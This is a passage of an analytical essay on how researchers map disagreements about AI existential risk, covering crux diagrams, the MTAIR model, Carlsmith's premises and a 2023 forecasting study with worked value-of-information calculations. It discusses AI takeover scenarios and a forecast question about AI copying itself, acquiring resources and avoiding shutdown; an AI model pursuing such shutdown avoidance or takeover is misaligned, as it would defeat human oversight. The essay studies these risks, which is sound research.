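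This is clear evidence of how Cottier and Shah chose what to map, but weaker evidence that anyone had overlooked a premise. Orthogonality, for instance, already had published defenses. The word "apparently" also suggests that they were reporting an impression, and they did not count how many people accepted the four assumptions. The more serious worry is that Cottier and Shah, though well informed, may not have noticed some shared assumptions. They could not have listed those in the caveat, and their way of choosing would have left them off the map too.

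The premise about deployment shows how much a crux map depends on who draws it. When Carlsmith divided up the argument two years later, he made a similar claim, that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems, one of his six premises.

The diagram also hints at how premises come to be included. Three of the 15 hypotheses concern whether AI's abilities will grow explosively, either on the way to AGI or after it. Cottier and Shah describe such growth as a central assumption of early arguments for AI risk, and as probably the most debated question of all. They thought that support for it had fallen considerably in the previous few years, partly because of what Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had written. The economist Robin Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about it long before that. A premise that nobody has yet attacked in print is harder to map than one that has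 been debated this much.

A conversation below the post supports this. A reader who was then working on nuclear war pointed out that the diagram covers accidents with AI but not deliberate misuse, nor ways in which AI could make other dangers worse. One of the diagram's makers replied that there was probably too little writing on those risks for a map to be useful. The reader agreed that less had been written about them, and that with fewer known disagreements "there's less to analyse and summarise". The reader guessed that this was because people often write about "AI x-risk" when they mean only accidents, so their readers rarely think about the other risks. If that is right, a map of existing disputes can help to keep attention away from risks that are already neglected.

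### What the successor added and what it left unfinished

Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a larger project led by David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander, built on the diagram. The team posted a map in parts from August 2021 and released a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in June 2022. They used software in which each hypothesis could have a probability, so a user could change one number and see how it affected the estimated risk of catastrophe.

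The new map was much wider. It began with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covered possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and how fast progress might be. It also covered mesa-optimizers, which are systems that develop goals of their own during training, and the effects of different kinds of safety research. It handled shared premises better than the 2019 map did. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* treats instrumental convergence as uncertain and divides it into two questions: how strong the thesis is in general, and how far advanced AI will meet its conditions. The map also includes human behavior, since governments or other institutions might stop a project from becoming too powerful, and the people who run a project might misuse an AI that does exactly what they want.

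The team acknowledged several gaps. It did not model catastrophe in detail, and stopped at points from which catastrophe seemed very likely. It left out the possibility that people lose control only temporarily, and the possibility that some advanced systems are aligned while others are not. The part of the map on whether advanced AI will behave like an agent that maximizes something was unfinished. The team described that question as a much-discussed point of disagreement, and the part on influence-seeking relies on it.

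Recovery and mixed worlds are more interesting omissions than the four premises of 2019. A reader of the map would have to assume that control, once lost, is never regained, yet no box marks this assumption. It may be right, but rejecting it could lower the estimated risk considerably. The team listed both omissions as limitations and said it intended to develop this part of the map further.

MTAIR's leaders also planned to collect experts' probabilities and run the whole model on them. By the last post in the series, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team had tested its interview methods on its own members but not on outside experts. Englander wrote in a comment around then that they had not got to much of the quantitative part. A follow-up in August 2023, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, contained numbers for Carlsmith's six premises, a much smaller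 structure than the original map. The team seems never to have added the planned expert estimates to the original map.

The 2023 model shows how a map can leave out the views of people who reject its assumptions. It used estimates from researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report, and it dates those reviews to August 2022. The median reviewer's figures implied a 9.15 percent chance of catastrophe. For a few reviewers, the software displayed "null" because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. Blanks don't affect a median, so the reviewers with the most basic objection had the least influence on the result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, still describes both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of key parameters as contested.

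The MTAIR team anticipated part of the problem. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, there may be less obvious fundamental differences beyond those the team had listed, and some people may not realize that even the obvious debates are open. The team asked readers to flag claims that seemed obvious to them, in case others disagreed. It also planned to add "meta-uncertainties" to the model, including how likely the model was to have the wrong structure and the possibility of unknown unknowns. Including these is sensible, but it only makes the answer less certain and doesn't show readers which premise to examine.

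### Putting a number on a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute went further than either map by scoring each possible crux. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define two measures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their report on the Institute's 2023 study. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs.

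Call the possible crux C, and let U be the "ultimate question", whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. P(U|C) is a person's probability for U on the supposition that C turns out true. The Institute measures accuracy with a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. VOI is the improvement in that score that a forecaster can expect on U from learning the answer to C:

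VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probabilities p and q,

KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This is the average log-score penalty for still using the old probability q when the new probability p is correct. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows faster as they move apart.

A simpler calculation gives much the same picture. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent and finds a crux with a 20 percent chance of coming true. If it does, the estimate drops to 6.2 percent, a fall of 18.8 percentage points. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent, up 4.7 points. The expected absolute change is

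0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7 = 7.5 points

Now suppose that the same person is 99 percent sure of some premise, and would put the risk at only 1 percent if it were false. To average out at 25 percent, the estimate must be about 25.24 percent if the premise is true. Learning that it is true would therefore move the person by 0.24 points, and learning that it is false would move them by 24 points:

0.99 × 0.24 + 0.01 × 24 = 0.5 points

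The crux scores about 16 times as high as the premise, even though nearly all of this person's estimate depends on the premise. The Institute's logarithmic measure narrows the gap slightly, to about 12 times, because it gives more weight to large surprises. The table shows that measure as a share of the maximum, which is what the person would gain by learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

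| | The crux | The premise |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true | 20% | 99% |
| Estimated risk now | 25% | 25% |
| Estimated risk if it is true | 6.2% | 25.2% |
| Estimated risk if it is false | 29.7% | 1% |
| Expected absolute change | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| VOI as a share of the maximum | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Change if the less likely answer is right | 18.8 points | 24 points |

Making the premise more important would hardly raise its score. Even if learning that it was false cut the estimated risk to zero, the expected change would still be only 0.5 points. At 99.9 percent confidence, the maximum would be 0.05 points. With complete certainty, the score is zero, because the person expects to learn nothing if the premise proves true, and the formula multiplies the effect of its being false by a probability of zero.

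A score of zero can also mean that the answer has no bearing on the risk. Two of the 37 candidate cruxes in the Institute's study concerned instrumental convergence. One was whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields independently developing convergent instrumental goals. The other was whether at least 40 percent of a panel of evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals. The median VOI for each question was zero in both the concerned and skeptic groups. It was also zero for whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030.

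Some of the concerned participants may have been so sure of instrumental convergence that four papers would make no difference, while others may have thought that a panel of biologists had little to teach them about AI. The scores alone don't show which reason applied, and the second would not involve a shared assumption.

### Two people who agree about a premise

To calculate VOD, Rosenberg and colleagues first measure how far apart two people are, then subtract how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer to C:

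VOD = D(now) − [P*(C) × D(if C) + P*(not C) × D(if not C)]

D is Alice and Bob's disagreement about U. It is the sum of Alice's gain in log score from switching to Bob's view, if he is right, and Bob's gain from switching to hers, if she is right. P*(C) is a compromise between their probabilities for C, calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds and taking the square root.

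In the report's example, Alice thinks there is a 99 percent chance that AGI will arrive, and Bob thinks there is a 1 percent chance. Alice puts the risk of doom at 60 percent whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts it at 60 percent if AGI arrives and 0.4 percent if it doesn't, which gives him an overall risk of 1 percent. Their disagreement is now about 1.28, using logarithms to base 10. It would be zero if AGI arrived, since both would then say 60 percent, and about 1.5 if it didn't. Their odds on AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, average out to even odds, so each outcome gets half the weight and VOD is about 0.52. A question with a positive VOD is called a "convergent crux", because the two should expect to disagree less once they have the answer, and a question with a negative VOD is called a "divergent crux".

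If Alice and Bob are both certain of a premise, VOD is zero for the same reason that VOI is. Supposing the premise is true doesn't change their disagreement, and the possibility that it is false gets no weight.

The same problem can arise when Alice and Bob are only nearly certain of a premise. In a modified example, Alice puts the risk at 25 percent and Bob at 2 percent. Both are 99 percent sure of the premise, and both would put the risk at 1 percent if it were false, so their whole disagreement depends on it. The gap between them is now 23 points. It would be about 23.2 points if the premise were true and zero if it were false, so the expected gap is 0.99 × 23.2, which is again 23 points. Measured by how much it reduces the expected gap, the premise scores zero. On the Institute's logarithmic measure, it scores slightly below zero, by about 0.3 percent of their current disagreement.

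The same holds whenever two people give a premise the same probability and each person's estimates of the risk are consistent. Each person's current estimate is then an average of the estimates they would give if the premise were true and if it were false, weighted by the probability of each case. Because both people use the same weights, the average gap between their estimates across the two cases is at least as large as the current gap. VOD therefore can't be positive, and the premise can't rank as a convergent crux, however strongly their conclusions depend on it.

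This makes the argument from the definition of a crux more exact, and it applies to well-run studies as much as to poor ones. The Institute asked its participants to look for questions with the largest expected effect on their beliefs, usually ones that would have an answer by 2030. That second condition excludes additional shared premises, such as complexity of value, which won't be settled by any particular date. The panel of biologists and neuroscientists was an inventive way around this, but it replaced the question of whether the thesis is true with whether a certain group would endorse it.

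### Asking what would follow from the denial

VOI is still a reasonable measure for its purpose, which is to identify questions whose answers are likely to be worth having. Someone who is rightly 99 percent sure of a premise should usually study something else first. But a person's 99 percent confidence comes from their thinking so far. If they have never examined the premise, they may be confident only because nobody around them doubts it.

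Suppose the person with the 25 percent estimate looks into the premise and becomes only 80 percent sure of it, without changing the risk estimates they would give if it were true or if it were false. Their overall estimate of the risk falls to about 20 percent, and the expected change from learning the answer rises from 0.5 points to 7.8. The premise now scores slightly higher than the crux. The person could not have learned this from the original VOI scores, which were calculated using their initial confidence in the premise.

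Asking people for their estimate if the premise were false avoids this problem. In the example, the answer is 1 percent, and the drop from 25 percent shows how much the estimate depends on the premise. Anyone who has calculated VOI already has this figure, since P(U|not C) is one of the inputs, but the formula multiplies its effect by the small probability that the premise is false. Ranking claims by the size of the change, as in the last row of the table, would put the premise above the crux.

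Rosenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that future work look for "red and green flags", events that would greatly change one side's view even if they are very unlikely. They also tried an alternative ranking that combines one group's probability for a crux with the other group's reactions to it. When they used the concerned group's probabilities, the question of whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown rose from eighth to second among the skeptics' cruxes. This is a good way to find claims that only one side considers settled, but it doesn't help with claims that both do, because swapping two nearly identical probabilities changes very little.

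The question about denial also has problems. People may not have a considered answer about a situation they think has a 1 percent chance of being real. If someone gives the denial no chance at all, probability theory doesn't define P(U|not C), so they can only imagine an answer. A trivial premise could also produce a large change. Nearly everyone's estimate would fall if electricity stopped working tomorrow, but learning that they assume it will keep working tells us little about the field. And although the question shows whether a premise is critical, which is an improvement over VOI, somebody still has to supply the premise.

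### What people noticed on the maps

The best reply to the case against crux maps is that a map is public, so people can see what is missing from it. The reader who raised misuse also noticed that the diagram's hypotheses, arguments and approaches were all technical. None concerned whether the people building AI would be careful. The reader suggested adding a crux such as whether AI researchers will be sensible "by default", and pointed out that Shah had expressed a view on it. Shah thought AI developers would probably fix safety problems properly, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The reader had the impression that many people at MIRI expected developers to patch over problems instead.

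One of the diagram's makers agreed that this was a real crux. The diagram helped here, because a gap in a list of boxes is easier to notice than a gap in a long conversation. But people were already known to dispute the missing claim, and the reader cited that dispute as the reason to include it, so the reader had found a missing crux rather than a shared assumption. The nearest thing to a shared assumption here is the broader idea that technical questions are enough to explain why people disagree about AI accidents, and the makers said they had limited the scope partly because of their own interests.

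People also find problems when they try to use a map. In October 2021 another reader who wanted to assign numbers to the 2019 diagram found that some arrows seemed to be missing. For example, no arrow linked AI turning out to be a collection of services with correcting mistakes along the way, though such services would give people many more good tools, which ought to make correction easier. In an earlier reply about a different arrow, one of the makers explained that some connections were too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow can hide an assumption just as a missing box can, because it implies that one thing has no important effect on another.

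Carlsmith's premises contain a better example. A comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a workshop at which research fellows compared the model with various stories of AI takeover. In some, an AI gained power entirely legally, or through manipulation and economic pressure. The fellows found that these stories didn't fit well with the premise that AI would do a trillion dollars' worth of damage on the way to taking over. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities together leaves out any takeover that skips this stage, so the total may be too low. The fellows could find this assumption without disagreeing with each other because they were checking the model against specific stories.

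Having to choose a number can also force modelers to state an assumption. The MTAIR team wanted an upper limit on the lead an AI project would need to overpower everyone else. In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, it assumed that a project responsible for more than half of the world's economic output would already have taken over most of the world. People arguing about AI takeover might easily rely on a threshold like this without mentioning it. Once the team had chosen 50 percent, anyone could ask why a project with half of the world's output could not still be subject to the world's laws.

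A different kind of map might reveal shared premises by showing where two sides don't disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the premises on each side of three public debates about AI and classifies their disagreements. One debate is between the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, who thinks that the risks are overstated and that gradual development can manage them. The disputes about existential risk were about what AI will do and what will cause what, not about which outcomes would be desirable. In a debate about AI companions, the speakers also disagreed about what a good human connection is. The lack of disagreement about values in the existential risk disputes suggests that both sides start from similar values, but doesn't prove it, because they may have been too busy arguing about forecasts to discuss them. A researcher who has both lists of premises can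 still look for the ones that match.

The most impressive case is "convergent rationality", one of the 15 hypotheses on the 2019 diagram, which holds that a sufficiently capable AI will come to act as a rational agent that chooses actions for their consequences. As far as Cottier and Shah knew, David Krueger had only recently named it. They wrote that it "seems to point at an important and commonly-held assumption", but noted some confusion over whether it was a theoretical fact about capable systems, a habit in how people describe them, or a result of people's incentives to build agents. If they were right that many people relied on the idea before anyone had named it, then it was a shared assumption that the field had not examined, and the diagram gave researchers a chance to reject it. In 2022, one of the eight DeepMind raters rejected a very similar idea, that everything tends towards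 reasoning from consequences. However, Krueger had named the assumption before it went on the map, and Cottier and Shah gave no figure for how many people held it.

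## What people with high and low risk estimates found they agreed on

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists selected for a record of accurate short-term predictions. The four-stage tournament rewarded both accuracy and written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, but neither had persuaded the other much, and the Institute could not explain the large disagreement that remained.

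Some readers of the results suspected that the two groups disagreed because the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their worldview. The Institute tested these theories in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, run under rules that both sides accept. The main task was to find cruxes, and most of the points the two sides agreed on emerged during that search.

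### Who took part and what they did

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited two groups of 11. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where they had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The Institute's researchers or other participants had also noticed that they reasoned well and were good to work with. For the concerned group, the team wanted people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first names, and the team then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

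"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading label, because many in the group described themselves as worried about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that advanced AI could make this century a turning point in history. Most also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent preparation in skeptical arguments. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

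Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, usually with a moderator present. The participants and the Institute came up with about 250 ideas, most of them for questions that would be answered by 2030. The Institute turned the best 33 into forecasting questions. Participants generally spent about ten minutes on a question, but they spent about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then put the risk from AI. The Institute calculated the risk their estimates implied for a "no".

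The risk was of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the Institute defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

### Estimates that hardly moved

| Estimated risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | April 2023 | End of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
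| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptic group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptic group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer together, but the skeptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Those three might have changed their minds without the study. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like an argument from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

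Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had worldviews that differed on much more than AI.

At the end, the team asked all participants for the best three arguments on each side, to check whether the two groups understood each other. Their answers overlapped considerably. Both groups wrote, for instance, that killing every human would be hard, and that the case for high risk relied more on theory than on evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, though some participants complained of it.

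The Institute's list of the arguments that concerned participants credited to the skeptics omits two that the skeptics included among their own best: the lack of evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and the view that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. Two concerned participants did mention how long it takes to build AI into an economy. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues think that timing and dangerous goals were behind much of the disagreement. The concerned participants may have known these arguments and thought them weak, since the question asked only for the best ones. Even so, summarizing an opponent's case is fairly easy if the summary can leave out what the opponent's estimate depends on.

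Small changes of mind are common in this kind of study. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects and describes the most common outcome as a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. About 34 percent of the scholars reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said that it was complicated. The survey left out people whose projects had collapsed, so the true record may be worse. The Institute's emphasis also shifted. The subtitle of its 2024 report referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, but the subtitle of the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), referred only to its "limits".

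### Each group would listen to its own side

Disagreement about what would happen by 2030 explained little of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. The best question for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

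Two participants, whom the Institute calls Blake and Yael, show how much this would help. Blake was a skeptic with an estimate of 0.2 percent and Yael was a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, so they were 22.7 points apart. If METR found the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, leaving them about 30.3 points apart. If it did not, Yael would go down to 19.4 percent and the gap would be about 19.2 points. A compromise between their forecasts gives a "yes" a chance of about 22 percent, so the gap they should expect is

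0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about one point less than before. The question removes about 5 percent of their disagreement by the Institute's logarithmic measure, the value of discrimination.

Most of that small gain comes from the chance that the answer is "no" and the concerned group lowers its risk estimates a little. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1 percent chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

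As of October 2026, the deadline is more than four years away, so the question can't resolve "no" yet. For a "yes", METR or a similar project would have to conclude that AI has all three abilities. An agent that gets around one company's restrictions would meet only part of that requirement. Even if a project reached that conclusion about all three, people could dispute the wording. James, a skeptic, objected in 2023 that AI might have the abilities only in a very weak form, and that a "yes" would probably make people work harder on safety.

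Apart from that question, the two groups wanted to know different things. The skeptics wanted to know whether weapons or other technologies able to cause extinction were on the way, and whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative. The concerned group wanted to know whether major powers would go to war and whether anyone would solve the alignment problem in theory. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5 percent or more in 2030. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic would not change their own estimate if those researchers did.

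Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants simply planned to follow their friends. Someone who trusts superforecasters' reasoning will take a change in the superforecasters' views as a sign that new evidence has turned up. But this means each group trusted its own side to notice what mattered, which is a poor way to find a premise that side has missed.

The longest-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the skeptics, and the highest skeptic forecast was lower than the lowest concerned one. Participants within each group were divided on what such growth would mean for safety. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no difference. Those who expected a lower risk argued that an economy growing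 so fast would have to have its AI under control.

### Powerful AI by 2100, and harm within a thousand years

The two groups agreed most clearly about how capable AI will become. The Institute defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median concerned participant gave it an 88 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median skeptic gave it 90 percent.

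If nearly all of the risk comes from powerful AI, the concerned group's final estimate of 20 percent implies a risk of about 23 percent once such AI exists (20 ÷ 0.88), and the skeptics' 0.12 percent implies about 0.13 percent. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the skeptics' with or without this adjustment, so disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive can't explain the gap. The explanation has to lie in what each group expects to happen after it arrives.

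The other agreement came from a survey on long-term outcomes, which one participant had suggested. Participants estimated the chance of at least one of three bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, deliberately or otherwise; the loss of half the human population; or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median estimate was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the skeptics.

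| When the first of these outcomes would happen | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The skeptic column adds up to more than 100 percent because each row's median may come from a different person.

The similar totals of 40 and 30 percent are limited evidence of agreement, because the two groups worried about different harms and expected them at different times. The concerned group expected the harm within a lifetime, while the skeptics expected most of it after everyone now living is dead. The totals also combine very different events. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12 percent and the skeptics' was 0.02 percent, a ratio of 600 to one. For misuse of AI badly lowering human well-being by 2100, the skeptics' estimate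 was higher, at 4 percent against 2 percent.

The Institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

The skeptics expected powerful AI this century, so they must have thought that many obstacles could still keep it from controlling the world. The Institute called three of them to ask what those obstacles were. They and others in the group described a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and thought that AI might run short of useful training data. Some pictured AI remaining a tool, more like the internet than a rival. The skeptics' median estimate was a 20.4 percent chance that powerful AI would be developed by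 2100 but not widely deployed, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

### Two chains of unlikely events

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many arguments about AI led back to disagreements that were not about AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that skeptics tend to see the world as more resilient and that the two sides differ over how well humanity can coordinate. Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people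 would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

The Institute also reports that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while skeptics tended to think such arguments rarely turn out to be right. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, because the skeptics can just point to history. Someone replied that this was true but didn't help the concerned group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. That person also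 thought it a bad sign that the arguments hadn't persuaded people with good forecasting records.

The description of the skeptics as distrusting long arguments also hides that both groups reasoned in a similar way. Skeptics said extinction by 2100 was unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants said survival was unlikely because many separate things would have to go right. One concerned participant, whom the Institute calls Teshi, named the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure".

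Suppose there are four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of happening. The chance that all four happen is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. Someone who thinks extinction requires all four steps will put its probability at 6 percent, while someone who thinks survival requires four such steps will put the probability of extinction at 94 percent. They use the same method but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what happens if a step fails.

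Both styles of reasoning treat one outcome as the default and work out the probability of the other step by step. This shared assumption is doubtful. There may be no default, because the future could hold many routes to extinction and many to survival, and each failure along one route could open others. The steps may also depend on each other, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can mislead. For example, a government that fails to regulate AI before an accident is probably more likely to fail afterwards. Teshi had described both styles, but the Institute did not ask the participants whether they accepted the idea of a default.

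There is some sign that the skeptics had not noticed how alike the two groups were. The first argument that the Institute lists from the concerned group is that survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the summary observed that this argument is missing from the skeptics' account of the concerned group's best arguments, which mentions fast progress and the difficulty of alignment. The skeptics seem not to have seen that the concerned group was using the skeptics' own favorite argument against them.

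### What passes the four tests

A finding counts as exposing a shared assumption only if someone has stated the premise clearly and measured agreement with it, the group had not already recognized it, and denying it would change the conclusion.

The forecast of powerful AI by 2100 is clear and measurable, and the Institute specified that a panel of economists would be asked whether it had come true. But the premise was hardly hidden, since it resembles the first of Carlsmith's six premises, which he had published two years earlier with a probability attached. The closeness of the two groups' forecasts, 88 and 90 percent, may still have surprised some of them. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI had overestimated other people's long-range estimates of the risk. But the Institute's 2023 report doesn't include either group's predictions of what the other would say about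 powerful AI, so we can tell that the groups agreed but not whether the agreement surprised anyone.

The agreement about severe harm within a thousand years is weaker evidence of a shared assumption. The claim is so broad that people can accept it for unrelated reasons, just as the DeepMind raters could accept that a "sufficiently" capable AI might take over. The main question also concerned only the years before 2100, so a skeptic who decided that the centuries after 2200 would be perfectly safe would have no reason to change an estimate of 0.12 percent.

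The figures on deployment are more useful, though they show a disagreement. In 2019, Cottier and Shah listed the deployment of AI where its failure could be catastrophic among the premises that seemed uncontroversial within AI safety. The skeptics of 2023 gave about a one in five chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used. These claims differ, since a few deployments in the wrong places might be enough for a catastrophe, but they are close enough to suggest that the premise was less widely accepted outside the field. The disagreement was probably not critical to the risk estimates. If all the risk came from AI in wide use, a concerned participant who used the skeptics' figure for non-deployment and changed nothing else would lower their risk estimate from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

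The best evidence that anyone discovered an unexamined assumption is a remark by a single participant. This member of the concerned group lowered their risk estimate from 21 to 18 percent and attributed the change to "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation" and about what society would do to prevent catastrophes, which they said they had not really included in their original estimate. Skeptics had argued throughout the collaboration that looking at AI's abilities in isolation is misleading. Their argument may have contributed to the change, but the news may have too.

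One person's testimony doesn't show that the group shared the assumption. Another concerned participant already had fairly high expectations of how seriously people would take the risk, and the public reaction exceeded them. But the first participant gave the kind of evidence that counts for this test, by explaining what had been missing from their thinking and what difference it made.

The same episode casts doubt on trying to find critical assumptions by asking people what they would think if an assumption were false. Concerned participants mostly forecast that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, but several of these participants changed their estimates after policymakers paid more attention to AI. Their answers could also depend on how long they thought. The Institute asked twice about "escalating warning shots", two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills people, with more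 deaths the second time. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37 percent. After about an hour, it was 17 percent, below the group's starting estimate. If the team had stopped at ten minutes, it would have listed the warning shots as a reason for alarm. With more thought, the median participant seems to have found them reassuring on balance, though individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

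The two instrumental convergence questions show a related difficulty. Their median value of information was zero in both groups, although both groups considered the underlying idea important to AI risk. The zeros may therefore reflect how the Institute worded the questions. Participants' short comments explain some of the zeros. Ume, a concerned participant, thought examples of AI developing instrumental goals would be easy to produce and so would prove little. Wesley, another concerned participant, thought everything depended on who was judging and what counted.

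### What neither group was likely to question

The Institute picked people who disagreed about how high one risk estimate should be, so anyone who thought the estimate meaningless had little chance of taking part. The skeptics had all spent months in a forecasting tournament and had done well enough to be noticed. The team chose the concerned participants partly for the forecast it expected them to give, and several also had strong forecasting records.

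Many participants said their long-range forecasts were very uncertain. A skeptic called Gus agreed with the "original view" of Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the study, that such forecasts are very unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. So the participants had examined the assumption that their numbers were accurate. But the study required a probability from everybody, and the answers ranged from 0.0000001 percent to 65 percent, so they had less occasion to ask whether a probability is a useful way to express what anyone knows about 2100.

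The estimates also depended on how catastrophe was defined. Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity permanently losing power, which could happen while billions of people are still alive. The Institute's main question counted only extinction and near-total collapse. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly by moving some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover", so the lower number didn't necessarily mean they had become more optimistic. The skeptics' argument that killing everyone is hard is a good reason for a low estimate on the Institute's question, but a much weaker reason to doubt Carlsmith's conclusion. The definition does not explain the whole gap between the two groups, however. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was 32 percent among the concerned participants and 1 percent among the skeptics.

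Both sides can also share a mistaken belief that they could have questioned. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Although they disagreed about the date, both groups thought it was at least eight years away. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 review of 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year, found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall, which gives neither side a reason to defer to the other about 2100.

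### Starting from agreement

Late in 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published a text that started from what its writers agreed on instead of looking for cruxes. The writers came from the opposing camps behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

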